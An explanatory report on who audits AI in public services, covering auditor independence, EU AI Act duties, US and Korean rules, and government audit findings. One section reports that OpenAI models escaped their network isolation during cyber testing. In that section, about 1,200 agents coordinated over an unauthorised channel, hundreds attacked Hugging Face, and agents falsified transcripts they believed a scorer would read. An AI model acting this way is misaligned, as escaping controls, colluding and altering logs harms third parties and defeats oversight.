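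There is no consensus on which changes are material. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a legal test under which a US government agency should have to go through a new public process if an update to an AI system in effect amends the rule the agency applies. Each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of its systems. Courts would then base their deference on whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards, rather than on its general expertise.

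An agency under Caputo's scheme could reuse one audit across thousands of decisions, which would make the oversight affordable. But the agency would also have a reason to prefer lenient standards, because passing the audit would protect it in court. A strict rule about updates could also delay the repair of a dangerous fault. The ambulance service could shorten that delay by repeating only the parts of the audit that an update affects. For example, an auditor can replay 300 recordings in an afternoon after each new version, but wait until next year to interview the night shift again.

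### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

If the triage firm chooses its auditor, pays the bill and can hire someone else next year, the auditor may lose its next contract if it writes a harsh report. Making the fee independent of the result helps only a little, because the auditor may still worry about future work. AI evaluators also depend on developers for access. An evaluator that offends a developer may be unable to examine that developer's next model, and other customers cannot replace that access.

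Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Some accounting rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are so few frontier AI developers that an AI auditor might struggle to stay below such a limit. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors from owning such shares and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

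Public bodies can have the same conflict. A health department that spent millions on triage software may not want to hear that it bought the wrong product. A national audit office has an advantage because the department cannot dismiss it.

One remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditors. Some of the best evidence comes from a field experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For some factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came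 from assignment alone. A reading from a chimney is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI system.

A regulator would find it difficult to assign auditors because so few people are qualified. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. A random draw could send an expert on biological weapons to examine an ambulance line. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because using them makes politically motivated investigations less likely, and a regulator that assigned every auditor could regain some of its power to start such investigations. Where the state runs the service, the regulator and the operator may answer to the same minister.

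With pooled fees, companies would no longer pay their auditors directly. Every provider or developer would pay a levy, and a separate body would hire the auditors. Auditors would then have to please whoever runs the pool, so if the industry runs it, they would still have a conflict of interest, though a milder one. The levy would also be hard to set fairly. A flat charge would burden a small triage firm more than a large developer, while a charge based on revenue could make a large, careful company pay for checks on a small, reckless one. Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but some are moving to exclude harm from AI from their coverage altogether. Brundage and colleagues think there is too little evidence to recommend any payment model, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

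Legal liability would give auditors a reason to be careful no matter who pays them. If a negligent report helped keep dangerous software running, injured patients could sue the auditor as well as the provider. But most auditors are far smaller than the firms they examine, and a single lawsuit could ruin them. They might refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where their work would be most useful. They may also fear that the audited company will sue them over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, and warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable. A cap on damages might be a workable compromise, though it could leave patients with little compensation.

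A public register would be cheaper, and could list who audited each system, who paid, what the audit covered and whether the auditors had financial ties to the company. Brundage and colleagues also propose a live public tracker of each developer's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. However, disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and a hurried buyer may treat any entry as approval. Companies could reasonably object to publishing security details, but they have much less reason to object to publishing the auditor's name and the scope of the work.

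Someone would also have to check the auditors. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Creating it would take time and legislation, and it could still come to share the industry's views.

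### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' skill at cyberattacks, the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

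OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to examine what had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents did. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

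The evidence was unusually rich, but the agents had falsified some of it. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. They succeeded in roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked, always on a small scale. Anyone who audits a system from its operating logs has to consider that the system may have altered them.

The evidence on the researchers' independence is mixed. They were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI also suggested changes, and the researchers edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions noted in the text. That assurance is valuable, but readers have to take the researchers' word for it.

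Wijk and colleagues set out to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour and did not measure OpenAI against a standard. They did not cover the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. An auditor would have wanted to examine both, because they bear on whether OpenAI is safer now. OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It says that the outside assessment informed its analysis and that CrowdStrike, the security firm behind the 2024 outage, helped validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the two reports only partly corroborate each other.

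This was a fairly independent accident investigation. It was not an audit, because it had no criteria and nobody was obliged to respond to it. It also depended on the consent of OpenAI, which, as Platformer pointed out, let the researchers in voluntarily and did not have to publish so much detail.

Two critics, Arnold and Llerena, consider that inadequate. Common Dreams reports that they propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and bring in experts such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

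Voluntary access had the advantage of letting the researchers start while OpenAI was still investigating, with help from staff who understood the systems. A government body might have been slower and had to deal with more lawyers. But the next company can refuse access, and the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. A federal investigator with METR experts on the team would keep much of the advantage and could also examine the repairs.

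### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month.

An outsider who works inside a developer for months can watch staff decide whether to release a model, while a visiting auditor might see only the minutes. This arrangement resembles AAL-3, in which auditors review training runs and releases as they happen. Continuous presence alone is closer to monitoring, but it becomes an audit if the outsider compares the developer's conduct with stated criteria and regularly reports conclusions to someone outside the company.

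Independence is harder to judge. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may gradually adopt their assumptions, though rotating the evaluators could limit this. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit, and would give the auditor authority to examine any system, process or decision. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company could also end the arrangement when an evaluator objects to a release. An embedded evaluator would meet most of the definition of an auditor if they could publish without the company's permission and the company could not remove them for doing so, but would be closer to a consultant if they reported only to its managers.

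An evaluator who works at an AI developer might learn that the new model version often misinterprets panicked speech. An ambulance service that uses the model through a chain of three contracts would benefit from this finding only if the evaluator were free to warn it or the developer were required to.

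## Who must be audited under the law, and by whom

The European Union has the most detailed law on checking AI in public services. From December 2027, it will require many suppliers to show that their systems are accurate, well documented and open to human supervision, but in most cases suppliers will check their own systems. Outside auditors already visit power companies and makers of medical devices, under rules that mostly predate modern AI. In the United States, the first legally required audits of the firms that train the largest models are due in 2028, in Illinois.

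### European providers assess themselves

The main duties in the EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components of infrastructure (point 2) and the triage of emergency calls (point 5(d)). The Act's term for the operator is "deployer". In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the combined text.

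Under Article 43(2), providers of both kinds of system follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside assessor. The triage firm would check its quality management against the Act's requirements, examine its own technical file and confirm that it had developed the software as the file describes. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. The firm has to keep the documents for ten years, and a national market surveillance authority can ask to see them, but nobody outside the firm has to read them before the software is used.

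The firm also has a large say in the pass mark. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider defines beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. If the triage firm decides that catching 95% of cardiac arrests is enough, its software can pass, although an independent auditor might have required 99%. Detailed technical standards would limit this freedom, but they are late.

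A provider assesses its system before release and again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A system that keeps learning in service needs no new assessment if it changes only within limits the provider set at the start. So when the model developer releases a new version, whether the triage firm must reassess its system may depend on how broadly the firm wrote its original plan.

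The rules are stricter for biometric systems such as face recognition. Unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards or specifications, it must have a notified body, an assessor authorised by a member state, assess the system. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors. Their certificates for these systems last at most four years, while a self-assessment has no expiry date.

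Internal control is defensible because assessors who understand AI are scarce, and a queue for certificates could delay repairs as well as new products. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to infrastructure and emergency systems later, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The Commission may struggle to judge how well internal control works, because no independent body routinely reviews the self-assessments.

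### What operators must write down

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to assess before first using a high-risk system how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The ambulance service would describe where and how often it uses the software, which groups the software is likely to affect, the risks to them, how people would oversee the software, and what the service would do if something went wrong. It would send a completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority and update its answers when circumstances changed. It could reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

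Operators of infrastructure systems under point 2 are exempt. The exemption makes sense for a pressure sensor, which treats every household alike, but less sense for a system that decides which district loses water pressure first in a drought.

The Act also has separate registration rules for infrastructure. Under Article 49, as adopted in 2024, providers enter most high-risk systems in a public, searchable EU database, and public bodies register their use of them. Infrastructure systems go on national registers instead. A public list of which software controls which waterworks would help an attacker, but without one, a journalist or a neighbouring utility cannot easily find out how many waterworks rely on the same dosing model.

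Operators of high-risk systems will also have to keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible". A power cut that engineers fix the same day may therefore go unreported, unless it injures someone, causes serious damage or infringes people's rights.

### Does "safety component" cover a system the service cannot run without?

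All these duties apply to AI in infrastructure only if the system is a safety component. The Act's preamble, quoted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Recital 55*, says that safety components directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". AI that infrastructure depends on usually is necessary. On a literal reading, the law would therefore cover an AI alarm that monitors a dosing controller, but not an AI controller that doses the water.

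The wording closely matches the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, which applied it to parts such as guards and emergency stops. The wording did little harm there because manufacturers had to assess the whole machine, including the parts that make it run. The AI Act requires no equivalent assessment of a whole waterworks.

The Act's binding articles support a wider reading. As amended, Article 3(14) covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. The Omnibus also added paragraphs 1a and 1b to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, efficiency, automation and convenience, but paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by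 the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that a test based on the consequences of failure covers systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot override an article. The better legal argument is therefore that the Act covers a system that infrastructure depends on if its failure would put people in danger.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) supports a narrower reading. It presents the new definition as a way to stop the high-risk category from growing too wide. It also emphasizes the purpose that the provider gives the system, and a provider can truthfully describe a dosing model as a way to save chemicals.

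Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the Omnibus became law, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks of physical harm or damage. The draft excludes systems that merely inform, organise or optimise. In one of its traffic examples, it treats a possible loss of service as insufficient. This is a serious limit for AI systems that infrastructure depends on, because loss of service is the main problem when one of them stops.

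The draft's examples do not apply Recital 55 consistently. The draft covers an AI system that spots overweight vehicles on fragile bridges. The Commission describes this system as unnecessary for managing the bridge and "comparable to an emergency button", which fits Recital 55. But the draft also covers a system that adjusts traffic lights, although a busy junction depends on its lights. It excludes a traffic analytics platform, partly because traffic can flow without it, which should not be a reason for exclusion under Recital 55.

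The electricity examples are even harder to reconcile. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page for companies, includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but excludes one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check. It also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that bad forecasts could affect grid stability and lead to supply faults, but excludes the system because its link to the harm is not direct.

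The European Commission would also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This helps the case for covering load-bearing systems, which by definition have no adequate substitute ready in time. It also sensibly rewards operators that keep a good fallback. However, the provider normally classifies the system, and it may know little about whether a customer's fallback works.

For the draft to cover a system, its user must also be a "critical entity", a body that a member state has formally identified as critical under the 2022 directive on resilience. As McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes, the same system falls outside the rules if an undesignated body uses it. Operators do not have to tell their suppliers that they have been designated. The Commission suggests that a provider can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or that an operator can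 require compliance in its contract without giving the reason. Either would work, but if neither happens, the provider may break the law without knowing it.

Suppose a European waterworks used the same kind of dosing model as K-water's Hwaseong plant. If a wrong dose could make people ill and nothing else would catch it, paragraph 1b would very probably cover the model. If separate hardware limited each dose and sounded an alarm, the Commission's draft would probably exclude the model. If the member state had not designated the waterworks, the draft would exclude the model in both cases.

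The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog by a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will have to address paragraph 1b. It will not be binding, according to the draft's general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). Only the Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

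### The delay to December 2027

None of the high-risk duties for infrastructure or emergency calls applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions.

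Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. The argument has some merit when firms assess themselves, because a firm that checks itself against vague criteria can conclude almost anything. But the delay also leaves the public without any assessment for another 16 months.

McCann FitzGerald explains that the Act will not apply to a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private water company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for many years outside these rules, provided that nobody significantly redesigns it. This gives companies a reason to buy early and avoid redesigning the system, even when it could be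 improved.

### Duties on model developers

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test their models, reduce serious large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The tests must include deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promised to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. The Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties since August 2026, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It has no fixed timetable for this, so it may never evaluate a particular developer's models.

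Developers must also give firms that build on their models documentation of what the models can and cannot do. If a model often misinterprets panicked speech, the triage firm has some right to know. The ambulance service has to rely on the triage firm to pass that information on, and the duty to include accuracy figures in a high-risk system's instructions starts only in December 2027.

The United States has no general federal duty to audit AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Those audits would meet more of the definition of an audit than anything in Article 43(2), because someone other than the developer would conduct them. They would not cover the triage firm, which is not a large developer. An annual audit may also be out of date as soon as the developer releases a new model.

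Two California bills addressed AI auditing, but neither, as introduced, would have required developers to undergo an audit. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer would have gained some protection if an injured person sued it. That protection would have given developers a reason to seek scrutiny, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. It would also have made it harder for an injured person to win compensation if the certifier had missed a dangerous fault. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and created a way to report their misconduct, which would have helped buyers check an auditor's record.

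On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Audits under the accord could begin well before those in Illinois and would cover companies whose models many public services depend on. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable, so a company could legally dismiss its auditor after a bad report.

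### Sectors that already send in auditors

Grid operators in the United States have faced compulsory audits since long before chatbots existed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards under a federal regulator's supervision, and regional bodies check compliance. At least once every three years, these bodies audit the organisations that run the main control rooms. NERC and the federal regulator receive the results, and a serious breach can lead to a very large fine.

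NERC's standards do not single out AI, but its cybersecurity rules can cover it. They apply to any computer whose failure or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. The operator must ignore any redundant equipment when judging this, which is the opposite of the Commission's approach to backups. The American rule covers more systems, and its coverage does not depend on an optimistic view of how well a backup would work.

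An AI system that adjusted power stations in real time would almost certainly be covered. An auditor could check who may change it, whether the operator records each software version and, for the more important systems, whether staff have rehearsed recovery. The auditor would have no specific standard for how often a model may be wrong. Genie, the chat tool that helps Californian engineers review maintenance requests, is probably not covered, because a bad answer today affects work planned for tomorrow or later.

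Medical device law comes closer to auditing AI itself. Under the EU's 2017 regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from a notified body. The notified body then audits the manufacturer at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. It examines evidence that the product works and must approve significant changes. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which is the weakness that Duflo's experiment in Gujarat exposed.

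According to the European Commission, a device that needs this outside assessment can also count as high-risk under the AI Act. From August 2028, the notified body will check the AI requirements as part of the same assessment. Notified bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, which leaves about six months to approve them before the duties begin. These audits do not cover hospitals, so a notified body can approve a product without seeing how a particular emergency department uses it.

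European operators of essential services also come under NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity that covers energy, transport, health, water, cloud computing and other sectors. National authorities can require regular security audits of the more important organisations. The authority or an independent body carries out the audit, usually at the operator's expense. The directive also requires backup and recovery plans. An audit can include an operator's AI systems, since they are part of its computer network, but it mainly examines security. A secure triage model could therefore pass even if it put stroke patients at the back of the queue.

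Auditors who wanted to examine control of an AI system could draw some criteria from ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 international specification that Sharma and Pursiainen point to. It covers whether people can observe the system, take control from it and verify that they can do so. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. If a regulator required it for load-bearing systems, auditors would have something much closer to a test of the fallback than they have now.

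### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its list of "high-impact" uses includes energy supply, health care and the production of drinking water, and for water it is not limited to safety components. K-water's automated dosing therefore fits the Korean law more easily than a similar European system would fit the EU's AI Act. It is less clear whether the Korean law covers Seoul's emergency callbot, since the list does not name emergency calls.

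In South Korea, businesses that supply AI must decide whether their systems count as high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If they do, the businesses must prepare a risk management plan, arrange human supervision and keep documents that show what they did. The law encourages them to obtain certification and to assess the effects on people's rights, but requires neither. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so for now Korean providers, like European ones, mostly check themselves.

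### Who has to examine the ambulance service's software?

The main duties look like this:

| Party | Who checks, and how often | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, infrastructure or emergency AI | The provider, before release and after substantial changes | EU AI Act, Article 43(2) | From 2 December 2027 |
| Provider, software that is a medical device | Notified body, at least yearly | EU medical devices regulation | In force; AI requirements from August 2028 |
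| Operator, public service other than infrastructure under point 2 | The operator, before first use | EU AI Act, Article 27 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Operator or cloud host, essential service | National authority or independent body, when the authority decides | NIS2 | In force where member states have adopted it |
| Operator, US grid control room | Regional reliability body, at least every three years | NERC standards | In force |
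| Model developer, most powerful models | The developer; the Commission may also evaluate | EU AI Act | In force |
| Model developer, large | Independent auditor, yearly | Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 |
| Model developer, accord signatory | External auditor | White House accord | Voluntary |
| Provider, high-impact AI | The provider; certification optional | South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force; grace period on fines |

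Suppose the hypothetical ambulance service is a public body in an EU country and has been using its triage software since 2026. The software is clearly high-risk under point 5(d), and under the Commission's draft it remains so even though one person takes the call and another sends the ambulance. Because the system is already running in a public service, the deadline is August 2030. If managers turned off the priority-setting and kept only the transcription, the software would no longer be high-risk, because the draft does not treat transcribing a call as evaluating it.

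The provider's description of its software largely determines whether an outsider examines it. If the provider says the software assesses patients' symptoms, the software may be a medical device, in which case a notified body will audit the provider every year. If the provider says the software only sorts calls, the provider will assess itself. The software might ask the same questions and assign the same priorities in both cases, although a regulator could challenge a description that didn't match what the software does.

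The model developer tests its model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but has no duty to find out how it handles a caller with a strong regional accent. The host's auditors look for security failures. The ambulance service will have to describe its human oversight and its response to failures, and can truthfully write that call-takers will use question cards.

None of these laws requires an independent person to compare the priorities the software assigned with what was wrong with the patients, or to count how many of its errors the call-takers catch. A national authority could order an audit of the service's continuity plan under NIS2, and a good auditor might then ask the service to handle calls for an hour with the software off. Without such an order, three neighbouring services could each list the same nine standby staff in their continuity plans and still complete every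 assessment that the AI Act requires.

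## What government auditors have found

In 2026, several government auditors reported on AI in their own governments' agencies. They mostly found that agencies were running AI systems without records to show that anyone had examined the risks.

In the United States, an inspector general audits and investigates a federal agency from inside it, but is independent of the managers who run its programmes. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Agriculture (USDA OIG) covers that department, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. Both report to Congress every six months, as in TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) and USDA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is part of Congress and often conducts audits at the request of members.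 In Canada, the Auditor General of Ontario heads an independent, non-partisan office of the province's Legislative Assembly.

Auditors who answer to a legislature are harder for a government to remove than those who answer to the executive. A president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Department of Agriculture's.

These offices can recommend that an agency stop using a system, but they normally cannot order it to, because an auditor with that power would later have to audit its own decisions. An agency can therefore agree with every finding and leave the system running. Recommendations still put some pressure on agencies, which usually reply in writing with a completion date, and legislators can question officials who miss it. An agenda from the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2026) shows that the Auditor General was due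 to brief its public accounts committee on her AI audit 13 days after publishing it. Her office will follow up on the recommendations after two years, which would be far too slow if a triage system were giving heart attack patients the wrong priority.

### The American duty to stop non-compliant AI

US federal agencies must themselves stop some AI systems. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set this duty in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which it sent them on 3 April 2025. In it, OMB mainly urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets conditions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, their access to government services, their health and safety, or critical infrastructure. A system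 can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, this single category replaced separate Biden-era categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety.

OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact unless an official explains in writing why they are not. These uses include safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services, medical diagnosis, and decisions about eligibility for benefits. Triage software at a federal ambulance service would almost certainly qualify. But the memorandum covers only federal agencies' own use of AI, so it does not apply to a city waterworks or to the New Orleans 911 district.

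For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The reviewer is less independent than an outside auditor because the reviewer and the developer may report to the same boss.

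Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", though it can keep the rest of the software. OMB does not define "safely". It asks for a fail-safe where practicable and a plan to discontinue a system that performs badly, but it does not specifically require agencies to keep the staff or older software that could take over.

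Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must justify each waiver in writing, renew it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

An agency that depends on an untested system could argue that pausing it for tests would be such an impediment. The exceptions in California's SB 833 had the same weakness. The chief AI officer also has a conflict of interest, because OMB expects the same person to "champion" the agency's AI goals. OMB says the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone denied a benefit by a non-compliant system probably could not use the memorandum to force a shutdown.

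### Unauthorised systems at the Department of Agriculture

USDA OIG checked whether the Department of Agriculture followed M-25-21 and older security rules. Between July 2025 and March 2026, its inspectors interviewed officials and examined records for all 82 AI uses that the department had listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. The office calls this an inspection, but it also meets the definition of an audit.

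USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reports that 73 of the 82 uses began running without an authorisation to operate, a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's risks and let it run. The department requires one for every computer system, including those that contractors or cloud companies supply. The 73 uses were also missing from its security-tracking database, and two of the other nine lacked required documents there.

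A system without an authorisation may still be secure, but it is harder to govern. An official who grants an authorisation can withdraw it, which gives the agency an orderly way to take a system out of service. The 73 uses had no authorisation to withdraw, and perhaps no senior official had accepted responsibility for them.

The inspectors also picked eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked how the department had classified them. The chief information officer's office had not performed or documented the required reviews. The sample was not random, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole department. But the duty to discontinue applies only to high-impact uses, so a department that has not identified its high-impact uses cannot know which ones it must stop.

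The department had met the requirements most visible to outsiders: it had appointed a chief AI officer and published a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory. It had not updated its internal policies, written a policy on generative AI or put the minimum practices for high-impact uses in place. The inspectors could not verify that the inventory was complete, because the department compiled it once a year from what AI system owners chose to report.

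The department agreed to all four recommendations and promised to finish the work between June and December 2026. None of the recommendations was to switch off the 73 unauthorised uses. The department promised a process for reviewing systems that already have an authorisation and new systems that need one. Taken literally, this promise leaves out systems already running without authorisation. The inspectors accepted the plan but said they would need to see a process covering both new and existing systems.

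### Missing records at the IRS

In autumn 2026 TIGTA reported on five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS select cases to work on. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment and that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. Four of the five had no records of data quality tests. The five came from an inventory of 225, so the results are not a failure rate for the whole agency.

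IRS staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data and judged it fit for use. They may well have, but without records nobody else can repeat the checks or see what they left out. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, managers agreed that better documentation would help but had not made it a priority. The data came from a warehouse whose web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the original systems for operational decisions, which seem to include selecting cases.

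Outsiders would have struggled to find out about many of these systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication, leaving 61, the same number that FedScoop found in the Treasury's public inventory. The public list therefore covered less than half of the agency's AI uses, though there are good reasons not to tell tax evaders how the IRS looks for them. The gap in the Small Business Administration's list was less defensible. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* reports that GAO found the agency did not consistently meet federal disclosure requirements.

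### Did any agency stop a system?

The IRS probably kept some systems running after the April deadline without the impact assessments that M-25-21 requires. In a response dated 21 September 2026, it promised to complete the assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November. It should have stopped those uses by the April deadline unless a waiver covered them. IRS managers said that by July they had still not received implementation guidance from the Treasury. This partly excuses the managers, but not the Treasury, which had known about the deadline for a year.

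USDA OIG marked the April requirement as unmet. Its report describes plans for new policies and assessments, but no shutdown. The department may still have stopped a system. OMB requires agencies to publish their waivers, but lists no public notice they must give when they discontinue a system. An agency could therefore switch a system off without the public finding out and still comply with the memorandum.

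The IRS had stopped work on some AI before the deadline because it was short of staff. By May 2025 its chief technology officer's AI team had lost half its people, and the agency had not renewed two contracts. The technology officer then paused or suspended support for 10 of the team's 11 AI uses, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026). The team worked on early trials, which are easy to abandon. In the same cuts, the unit that compiles the IRS inventory lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. An agency that loses staff may drop its experiments while its established systems keep running with fewer people to check them.

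Agencies had a year's notice, and if nothing happens when they miss the deadline, they have little reason to meet the next one. One can still argue against switching off a useful system over a missing document, since pausing a model that selects tax cases could cost the government revenue, and pausing one that processes benefits could delay payments to people who need them. The IRS case would have been a fairly good place to enforce the rule, because the agency began using AI to classify returns and select issues only in 2017 and had managed without it before. A short pause would probably have done limited harm, provided that enough staff still knew the older methods.

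### Ontario's tests of medical note-takers

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers January to November 2025. It includes unusually direct evidence of how AI systems performed, because the province had tested AI scribes before buying and kept the results. AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and write a note for the doctor.

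Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations. Medical professionals from two health organisations marked the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses, when nobody had mentioned masses. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

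The scoring system made it possible to approve a product despite such mistakes. Accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159. A bidder needed 371 points in total but no minimum on any one criterion. A bidder could therefore score zero for accuracy, security and control of bias and still pass with as many as 437 points.

Two recordings are too few to give a reliable error rate. The companies produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, although they signed statements that they had not edited the notes. Under official guidelines, doctors should review each note, and a careful doctor would catch a wrong drug, but the province did not require the software to make doctors confirm their review.

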